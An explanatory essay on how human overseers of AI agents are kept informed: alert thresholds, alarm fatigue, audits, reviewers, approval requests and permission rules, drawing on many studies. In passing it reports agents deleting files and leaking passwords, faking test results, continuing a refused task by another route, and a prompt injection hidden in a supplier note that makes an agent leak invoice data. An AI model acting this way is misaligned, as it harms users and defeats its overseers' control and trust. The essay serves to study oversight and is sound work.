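An auditor's needs are easier to meet because she doesn't have to read the record while the payment is waiting. The company can store all 321 entries and show the manager only those worth reading that day. It could also pick a few invoices at random for a full check, including ones for which the model found nothing worth reporting. Most of that reading wouldn't be worth the time for today's payments alone. But if the model estimates a 5% chance of fraud for a group of invoices and the checks find that 30% are fraudulent, the company will learn that its display has been leaving out facts the manager needed.

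## Letting risk and uncertainty set the amount reported

Random checks can reveal what reports omit, but someone still has to decide how much to report about each action. A natural rule is to report more when the risk is higher, but "risk" covers several quantities, and some of them call for something other than a longer report.

### Five reasons to involve the overseer

The invoice agent could need the finance manager for any of these reasons:

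| What is high | Case | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | The agent often confuses two similar account codes, and each mistake takes a minute to correct | A weekly list of doubtful codes |
| Size of harm | It is about to pay £250,000 to a supplier the company has used for years | A one-line alert, although an error is unlikely |
| Irreversibility | £18,400 will go to a new account at five o'clock and may not come back | A pause until she answers |
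| Uncertainty about facts | A smudged invoice could read £1,840 or £18,400 | More detail, with the scan beside the purchase order |
| Uncertainty about what she wants | A supplier offers 2% off for payment today, which would leave little cash for Friday's wages | A question |

The probability of error can be high when the agent's uncertainty is low. The agent showed no uncertainty about payment 27, so a rule requiring it to report when uncertain would not have helped.

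Irreversibility matters because it determines whether a report can wait. Suppose an action has probability $p$ of being wrong, an error costs $L$, and the manager would spot the error whether she heard about it before or after the action. If she hears afterwards, she can recover a share $r$ of the loss. If the agent waits for her, the delay costs $d$. Waiting is better when

$$p\,L\,(1-r) > d$$

Whether an agent should pause before acting depends partly on how much of a loss its overseer could recover afterwards. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of losing 100, and waiting for the overseer would lose 2. If she could recover 90% of the loss, waiting would prevent an expected loss of only 0.5, so the agent should act and tell her afterwards. If she could recover nothing, waiting would prevent an expected loss of 5, so the agent should pause.

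In the discount case, the agent doesn't know the manager's own preference, so more detail wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose the right choice is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and the agent is 60% sure which she prefers. Guessing is then worth 6 on average. If having to answer a question reduces the value to her by 3, asking is worth 7, which is better than guessing. At 80% confidence, guessing is worth 8, so the agent shouldn't ask.

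Answering an AI's questions burdens the overseer, although there is little evidence on how much. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways for an AI to support high-stakes decisions. People trusted the AI less when it asked them questions than when it gave a plain text explanation, and the questions may have added mental effort.

### The arithmetic of alerts

An alert takes the overseer less time to read than a page of detail, but she may get many alerts. For example, a larger company's agents might take 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Software gives each action a risk score and flags those above a threshold. A strict threshold catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A loose threshold catches 99% but wrongly flags 20%. The overseer has time to examine 60 flags a day.

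| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Harmless actions flagged, out of 990 | 49.5 | 198 |
| Total flags | About 59 | About 208 |
| Share of flags that are real | 15% | 5% |
| Harmful actions she finds by examining up to 60 flags, picked at random | 9 | About 3 |

With the loose threshold, the overseer misses about seven harmful actions a day because she never reaches most of the flags. This happens even though the loose threshold fails to flag only one harmful action every ten days, compared with one a day for the strict threshold. She would have to examine 189 of the 208 flags to find as many harmful actions as she does with the strict threshold.

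Even an overseer with unlimited time might not want the loose threshold. It adds 149 flags to catch 0.9 more harmful actions, or about 166 checks for each one. If a check costs 2, the extra flags are worth checking only if a harmful action costs more than about 330. A large enough harm can therefore justify a lower threshold, if someone has time for the extra checks.

The low figure of three also depends on her choosing flags at random. If the software listed the 208 flags from highest risk to lowest, the first 59 would be the ones the strict threshold selects, and she would find 9 harmful actions. A long list does little damage if the ranking is good and she starts at the top.

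People who build real detectors have to make the same choice of threshold. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* used public data from wearable sensors to test a model that could warn hospital staff when a patient gets out of bed. At a threshold of 0.20, the model detected 94.1% of the relevant moments and gave 4.0 false alarms an hour, or 96 a day. Raising the threshold to 0.70 cut false alarms to 0.7 an hour, or about 17 a day, but the model then detected only 87.0% of the relevant moments.

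#### One threshold for different harms

A limit on the total number of alerts is harder to meet when a system watches for several kinds of harm, because the alerts for each kind add up. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alerts for nine symptoms that can worsen after cancer treatment. The researchers first allowed an alert for each symptom before 10% of treatments. For nausea, 28.5% of the alerts were correct, compared with a base rate of 9.2%, and they caught 34.5% of the cases. But the alerts for all nine symptoms together covered 35.7% of treatments.

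The researchers then tried two ways to bring the total down to 10%. One gave every symptom the same small quota, and the other used a single threshold, a 41% risk of deterioration, for all nine. The single threshold made alerts more accurate for seven symptoms but produced none for anxiety and nausea, which worsened least often.

An agent with a single probability threshold could fail in the same way. It might send the manager many alerts about account codes, which it often gets wrong, and none about fraud, which is rare. Multiplying each probability by the size of the harm, as the Shuttle engineers did in their urgency list, would correct this, but only if someone has estimated the harms.

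### How people respond to alarms

The arithmetic assumes that the overseer examines her sixtieth flag as carefully as her first, even if nearly all the others were false. Operators of industrial alarms often become less careful in that situation. Wiczorek and Meyer explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that designers in almost all safety-related workplaces set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. Most alarms are then false, and operators who lose trust in them respond late or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

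Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested whether a stricter alarm might work better for this reason. They analysed the results of 59 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. A new container arrived every six seconds, and the students had to decide whether to repair it while working out orders for chemicals. About 30% of the containers were faulty. The students couldn't inspect them, so the alarm was their only evidence of whether a particular container was faulty.

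The alarm systems in the experiment were equally good at distinguishing faulty containers from sound ones and differed only in their thresholds. The loose alarm was correct 43% of the times it sounded, compared with 69% for the strict alarm. Most students with the loose alarm responded to some alarms and ignored others. Although the strict alarm was designed to miss more faulty containers, the students who used it missed significantly fewer than any other group because they stopped ignoring alarms.

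Everyone with the strict alarm made the same number of errors, presumably because they all repaired a container when the alarm sounded and never otherwise. They did best by adding no judgment of their own. That is sensible when there is nothing to check, but the company employs a finance manager because she can check things, by phoning a supplier or remembering a conversation. The experiment shows that low thresholds can make people ignore good alarms, but it is weaker evidence of how well people investigate them.

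The 1,000-action example has a smaller share of correct flags than this experiment did, with only 15% correct at the strict threshold and 5% at the loose one. Zirk and colleagues report that in earlier research, considerably more people ignored nearly all alarms once fewer than 40% were correct. An overseer might therefore start skipping flags even when she has time to examine them all.

Hospital evidence supports this. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers who used default alarm thresholds with 15 who used thresholds fitted to the patient's condition. The second group got fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. Across both groups, people who reported a higher workload tended to answer fewer alarms (correlation −0.54). The correlation alone doesn't establish that workload made them ignore alarms.

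Not every study finds a cry-wolf effect. In the road-hazard experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings even when they were fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. Drivers can usually see a road hazard through the windscreen, so they may depend less on a warning than the students in the chemical plant did.

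#### Alarms with several levels

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, distinguishes probable problems from merely possible ones, for example with red and yellow lights. It is meant to catch as many problems as an alarm with a loose threshold, without treating every flag alike. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey found that people trusted graded alarms more than on-off ones, complied with them more often, and did better both at handling alarms and at a second task. When people could check alarms against the raw data, they handled alarms better with either system, but checking made them worse at the second task only with the on-off alarm.

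Later results are less favourable. In the chemical plant experiment, a three-level system did not perform significantly better than the loose on-off alarm. A four-level system did, but 10 of its 14 users ignored most of the weakest warnings, and half treated the stronger warnings like full alarms. Many were in effect using the four levels as a strict on-off alarm, and they did worse than people given an actual strict alarm.

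Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from a third level. They also concluded that alerts prone to missing events hurt performance, and that four false alarms for every miss improved it. This contradicts the plant experiment's case for strict thresholds, so the best ratio of false alarms to misses probably depends on the harm, what else the person is doing and whether she can check.

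Extra levels seem most likely to help if each one calls for a different action. For the invoice agent, red could mean the payment waits for the manager, yellow could mean she should look at it before she goes home, and no colour could mean it goes into the pool for random checks. If yellow only means "somewhat worrying", she has to decide each time whether to treat it as red or ignore it.

### Adjusting reports to the person

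The useful amount of information also depends on the overseer's trust in the system and her workload. If she trusts the system too much, she may need reasons for doubt, and if she is overloaded, she may need a shorter report. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a system that estimates both trust and workload and adjusts its displays accordingly.

Participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen, and before each one they chose light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy. Meeting gunmen in light armour cost another 20 seconds. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and a robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which armour to wear. It had three levels of transparency:

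- Low: whether it had detected gunmen, and its recommendation.
- Medium: the same, plus a bar with its sensor reading.
- High: all of this, plus seven thermal images from inside the building.

The low level had almost no value for a participant who knew the robot's accuracy and cared only about search time. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following its advice takes $3 + 0.3 \times 20 = 9$ seconds on average, while heavy armour always takes 7. Such a participant would have worn heavy armour everywhere, unless the sensor bar or the images gave her a reason not to. Akash and colleagues did not tell participants how often the robot failed.

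The researchers modelled each person's trust and workload as either high or low. Nobody can observe these states directly, so the model infers them from whether the person followed the last recommendation and how long she took to respond. It also estimates how each level of transparency is likely to change them. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The researchers fitted it to data from 196 people, then used it to choose the level of transparency that would best combine correct decisions with fast responses.

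The chosen policy varied with the stakes. Wrongly recommending heavy armour wastes only 4 seconds, so the policy aimed to increase trust when recommending it. Wrongly recommending light armour could waste 20 seconds, so the policy gave more information to people who seemed too trusting. When the researchers weighted speed and correct decisions equally, the policy never showed the thermal images. When they gave correct decisions more weight, it showed the images to people whose estimated trust was very high.

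Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people after exclusions, tested the policies. Always showing the images led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive policies were between high and low transparency in both accuracy and speed, so a designer could use them to choose a compromise, but they did not beat the best fixed display on either measure.

The model's definition of trust is also simplistic. People with high trust have a 98% chance of following a recommendation, and people with low trust have a 99.7% chance of rejecting it, so "trust" is nearly the same as having agreed. The model does not distinguish a participant who rejects bad advice because she studied the thermal images carefully from one who distrusts robots.

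#### More recent tests

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided this problem by asking people directly. Some participants were laypeople answering science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms. Each answered 30 questions with help from a simulated AI. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

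When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, their trust in it strongly affected whether they accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when it was above 8. Each change reduced the error it targeted, and people's final decisions improved. Showing the explanations every time worked less well, and always showing the doctors supporting explanations made their decisions worse. In the science task, making overly trusting people wait ten seconds before answering also reduced overreliance, even though it gave them no extra information.

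A test with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave results similar to those of the larger set of simulated tests, though the model was small and each group had only 30 people. When participants' trust was very high or very low, their accuracy on questions where they disagreed with the model was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without them.

However, an overseer is unlikely to rate her trust after every action. The researchers tried five ways to infer trust from the record of answers, and the best had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. None could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer within seconds, which gave them a good basis for adjusting their trust, whereas the finance manager finds out about a fraud weeks later.

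Software that adapts its explanations to a user's trust could also wear down justified scepticism, because it can detect when someone is sceptical and respond with arguments for its own answer. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such methods to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

### Ranking explanations by uncertainty and consequence

A system can also adapt to the situation without estimating anything about the person. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) explored this with people supervising several search-and-rescue drones. Each drone could change its behaviour, for example by flying lower in mist or following a person it had spotted, and then explain the change on a map.

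In a preliminary exercise with 26 students, 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. The researchers then redesigned the display to show a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision was below a threshold, and otherwise a short label giving, for example, the event and the drone's response.

Seventy-eight online participants each watched one of five 90-second videos, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two of the videos, two drones reported events at once and one drone was mistaken. Among the online participants, 64% of those who saw short explanations understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanations. With about 16 people per video, the difference is only two or three people, so it is suggestive at best.

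Participants correctly reported about four details on average, no matter how many events had occurred. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. But they measured what people remembered after the video froze, so the limit of four, like Miller's seven, is more relevant to a fast-moving situation than to a list of invoices that stays on the screen.

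They also propose ranking simultaneous explanations by how uncertain a drone is and how serious the consequences of its action could be. A drone that may have found a victim would get more space than one that has noticed mist. This is sensible, but the study did not test it. The researchers instead tested a simpler rule of withholding details when a drone is confident, which fails when the drone is confident but wrong. In one video, a drone confidently reported mist that wasn't there, so the display left out the detailed explanation, and only two of the seven experienced participants noticed the mistake.

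### When the risk estimate is wrong

All methods that base the amount reported on risk depend on someone's estimate of that risk. If the agent makes the estimate itself, it will report least about the errors it hasn't noticed, as with payment 27.

Risk estimates are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that 5% of actions rated at 5% risk go wrong. Without calibration, an overseer who asks to see every payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud can't know which payments she will be shown.

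Good calibration on average isn't enough for deciding what to report. Suppose the agent gives each of 1,000 invoices a 2% risk of fraud, and 20 turn out to be fraudulent, so its estimates are perfectly calibrated overall. If 15 of the frauds are among the 50 invoices with new bank details, the true risk is 30% for those and about 0.5% for the other 950. The agent's estimates would pass an overall calibration check, but they are useless for deciding which invoices to show.

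Calibration is also hard to check near the threshold, where it matters most. The bed-exit model predicted an average risk of 2.01%, very close to the actual rate of 2.12%, and its highest and lowest estimates were accurate too. But it gave few estimates in between, so there was less evidence about the actual risk at a threshold of, say, 0.35. Dangerous actions by an agent are likely to be rarer than bed exits, so a company may need months to collect enough of them for this check.

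Srinivasan and Thomason also tested an overconfident AI, whose answers were right less often than its stated confidence implied. Showing supporting explanations to distrustful users helped most with this AI. This is encouraging, but those participants saw every mistake immediately, and distrust was more common than with the calibrated AI. An overseer who rarely learns whether an overconfident agent was right has less reason to distrust it.

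### Can scepticism force disclosure?

An argument from economics suggests that the overseer could get the missing information by assuming the worst whenever the agent leaves something out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the goods.

Suppose, for example, that the invoice agent is trying to get the manager to approve five payments, and has evidence that would lead her to rate their safety at 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. If it shows no evidence, she rates each payment at the average, 50. The agent does better by showing the evidence for the two safest payments. She then rates the remaining three at their average, 30, so the agent gains by showing the evidence for the 50-rated payment. The last two now average 20, so it gains by doing the same for the 30-rated one. Only the worst payment is left, and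 the manager can infer its rating of 10 from the agent's silence.

The conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The agent knows how risky each payment is. It did not know this about payment 27.
2. The manager knows that the agent has the evidence. Otherwise, silence might only mean that it never looked.
3. The agent can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A recording of a phone call to the supplier would meet this condition, while the sentence "supplier verified" would not.
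4. The agent wants approval, and she knows it. An agent that is indifferent to a refusal has no reason to avoid one.
5. Showing and reading evidence cost nothing.
6. The manager notices every silence, assumes the worst and acts accordingly.

The last two fail when the overseer's attention is limited. If she can examine only 60 of 1,000 actions a day and picks them at random, she will miss 94% of the agent's silences, so the agent loses very little by staying silent. It also gains little by disclosing good evidence if she is unlikely to read it. She could refuse every action she hasn't examined, but that would block about 930 harmless actions a day to stop 9 or 10 harmful ones.

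The overseer's scepticism may even make reports worse. If the agent expects her to punish omissions but not length, its safest course is to disclose everything. The changed bank details are then back at entry 214 of 321, where she may miss them even though the agent disclosed them.

The argument works better when software checks for missing evidence. The company could automatically block any payment to a new account unless the phone system has a record of a call to the supplier. This rule always treats a missing record as a warning sign, and it takes none of the manager's attention until it blocks a payment. The agent doesn't have to understand the risk, but someone has to know in advance which evidence to require.

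### Full logs, random samples and a separate reviewer

For risks nobody listed in advance, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. It first needs a full log, written by software the agent can't alter, so that someone can check the agent's claims later.

Random samples show whether the risk estimates can be trusted. At the strict threshold, the software misses one harmful action a day, which is among the roughly 941 actions it doesn't flag. Someone who examines 20 of these at random each day will find a harmful one about every 47 days, so sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors, but it is much better at detecting when the software has stopped working. If the software stopped flagging harmful actions altogether, 20 days of samples would turn up about 4 of them on average, compared with 0.4 if it were working.

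Checking random samples leaves the overseer less time for flagged actions. If she can examine only 60 actions a day and picks 20 of them at random, she has to skip about a third of the flags and catches three fewer harmful actions a day. A company might therefore take a smaller sample or have an auditor without a daily deadline check it. In either case, the agent should not choose the sample or be able to predict it.

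A separate reviewer, a person or another AI system, can estimate the risk from the log without relying on the agent's account. Suppose the original software misses 10% of harmful actions, and the reviewer misses 20% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss only $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$ of harmful actions. If the same convincing email fools both, they could miss as many as 10%, no better than the original software alone. A second copy of the same model is therefore a weaker check than a reviewer that uses different information, such as the supplier's confirmed phone number.

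Adding a reviewer can also overload the overseer. With independent errors, the two systems would flag about 106 actions a day, including 9.8 harmful ones. If she examined 60 at random, she would find only 5.5 harmful actions, fewer than the 9 she finds with the strict threshold alone. She should start with the roughly 10 actions that both systems flag, because about 7 of those are harmful. If she then went through the original software's remaining flags, she would still find 9 in total, but she would find most of them early in the day, before reviewing dozens of false alarms.

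## Approval requests, action traces and summaries from AI agents

Once someone has decided which actions the overseer should know about, the agent can report them in an approval request before a single action, in the action trace, or in a summary of the outcome. For invoice 27, the finance manager might see one of these:

- Approval request: "Update bank details for supplier 27?"
- Action trace: all 321 entries.
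- Summary: "40 invoices paid."

Only the approval request makes the agent wait for her. But it describes the next step, and the reason to worry may be in an earlier one. She would need to know that the new details came from an email.

The trace contains the email and the change, but it has no entry showing that nobody made the phone call. An agent that writes its own entries may also misdescribe its actions or reasons.

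The summary is quick to read but repeats any mistake the agent hasn't noticed, so it counts the fraudulent payment among the 40.

### Checking an agent's finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in an AI agent's traces and summaries. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web, runs code and handles files.

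In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could correct the agent and try again, but the result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

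The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the pizza order and believed it, although the basket contained two.

Participants called the trace verbose and repetitive. Many checked only the final answer, or looked further only when something in it seemed odd. Some noticed problems but did not act on them. One saw that the agent had not used the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought that was good enough.

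#### Three ways to condense a trace

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. They looked at tasks the agent had already finished and judged whether its answer was correct. The full trace stayed available beside each display:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots.
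- The specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick for each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because a sensible series of steps can still include one that was badly executed. For example, "Read invoice, check supplier, schedule payment" is a sensible process, but the flowchart would look the same for the fraudulent payment and the honest ones.

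Participants liked the specification best of the three, especially the list of assumptions. But some felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

The comparison is rough. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only about six judgments.

#### A faster interface with the same number of missed errors

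For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A question mark distinguished requirements the agent could not confirm from those it had failed. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace, and half the answers were wrong.

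The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. The researchers treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per judgment | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
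| Time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | Includes zero |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the interface did not help them find more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting correct answers that people had rejected with the original trace.

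Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface. The researchers suspect the green ticks may have contributed, because the interface ticked every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was wrong. An invoice report built this way might show a tick beside "supplier's bank details up to date" even if they were out of date.

With so few people, these results are uncertain. Only one of the paper's nine intervals excludes zero, and barely: the one for participants' confidence when they missed errors. It is based on about 22 judgments, some probably from the same people. The time saved when catching errors could also be due to chance. Participants could use the browser freely, so many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

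### What approval requests prevent and what they miss

Checking an agent's actions afterwards doesn't help if the damage is permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to people's files. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 describe a weakness without showing any effect.

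In the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks the researchers examined, agents overwrote source files, deleted personal documents and leaked passwords. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where a report showed whether the user could recover, the loss was at least partly permanent in 40% of cases, and recovery took substantial effort in another 29%.

The agents' own accounts of the damage were unreliable. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but harm that users miss is less likely to be reported. Public reports also can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the runs that went well.

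An approval request could have stopped some of these actions if the user had understood what would happen. Zhong and colleagues point out that users often can't tell from a command what it will do to their files. For instance, a routine command to build a program may run code from a component someone else wrote, but the request shows only the command.

#### Approval fatigue

Users also have to read the request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about the permissions they give to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests:

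- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

About three-quarters of participants said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing.

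These are self-reports, and the researchers did not check them against records of what participants approved. Salerno and colleagues do cite a figure from Anthropic for actual behaviour, which is that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue. If 99% of an agent's requests were harmless, an overseer who read every one carefully would approve more than 93%. Measuring fatigue would require testing whether people catch fewer bad requests late in a session than early in it.

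Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but continued the task in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the finance manager refuses the change to supplier 27's record, she presumably doesn't want the agent to send money to the new account at all.

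### Remedies and what they ask of the user

The proposed remedies move the user's effort to different points in the run:

| Remedy | What the user has to do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| More informative requests | Read more about each action | An accurate record of earlier steps |
| Standing rules | Decide in advance what the agent may do | Rules that fit cases the user hasn't seen |
| Approval of a plan | Judge the whole plan before the run | A run that goes roughly as planned |
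| Automated screening | Judge only the actions that software passes on | Software that recognises risky actions |
| Changes held for review | Check the results before they take effect | Actions that can wait |

#### Requests that show the consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The request seems fine because the user has approved this auditor and the file name looks normal. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

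Their alternative request quotes the original instruction and states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, so the user still has to compare the agent's actions with the instruction. The statement comes from separate software that records what the agent does and tracks which files were used to make others, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

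The researchers compared four kinds of request, with 20 volunteers for each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
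| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though they made only 12 decisions and had little time to get tired. Some apparent approval fatigue may therefore be due to a lack of information.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The new request also didn't help when a violation depended on several intermediate steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

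Better requests take time to review. If the invoice agent asked before each of its 321 steps and the manager took 33 seconds over each, she would need about three hours. At the rate in the experiment, she would also refuse about 140 out of 990 harmless actions, although people who expect half of all requests to be unsafe are probably more suspicious than she would be. Requests this detailed make sense for only a handful of actions a day, so something else has to reduce the number of requests.

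#### Rules set in advance

A user can avoid repeated requests by deciding once what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

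One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model passed to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated screening | Own rules |
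|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. The difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automated screening did not.

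Yan can't determine why this group approved more, and some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and nearly everyone in all three groups allowed it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. That explanation is less plausible when participants approved actions they had said before the task that they would never want. In the group with rules, 56 requests were for such actions, and participants approved 24 of them.

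"Never" works well when every action of a kind is unwanted. It would have blocked both attempts to read private data without obstructing any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. This is understandable, because they didn't know what would come up that day. The invoice company knows more about its work, so it could forbid the agent to change bank details at all. It would lose very little, because a person can make the few legitimate changes.

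Broad permissions bring the opposite problem. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, observe that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do. Only two of the 21 commercial and open-source systems they surveyed offered any way to narrow those permissions again. An agent can also do too much without exceeding its permissions. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well.

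#### Approving a plan

Approving a plan requires one careful decision at the start, when the user is already thinking about the task. Magentic-UI lets users edit its plan before it acts. But a plan can't list choices that nobody foresaw. The aquarium plan had no step for a missing youth price, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants often changed their own goals once they saw partial results. They also cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a faithful account of what the agent will do.

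A later check can make up for some of this. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the end result. Software can also compare the run with the plan. The finance manager would have approved eight steps per invoice, none of which changes a supplier's record. Software could let the agent perform those steps without asking and send her a request only when it attempts a different one, so on the day of the fraud she would have received one request instead of 321.

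#### Automated screening by risk

Risk-adaptive screening software approves an agent's low-risk actions itself and asks the user about the rest. Wang and colleagues surveyed products up to April 2026 and found that 15 of 21 systems ask for approval while the agent runs, but they wrote that risk-adaptive screening had "zero production adoption".

That claim isn't true now, and it was already doubtful then. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. Salerno and colleagues write that Anthropic introduced it partly to reduce approval fatigue, and Yan cites an April 2026 stress test of it. Yan also reports that Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they can't see into. Simpler screening was also in use. Zhong and colleagues list coding agents that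 come with a hundred or more fixed rules for which commands to allow, refuse or ask about.

The stress test, as Yan summarises it, found that automated systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The checking model is open to the same deception as the agent, and it may also lack information that the instructions don't contain, such as how much risk the user will accept. A better model would still lack that information.

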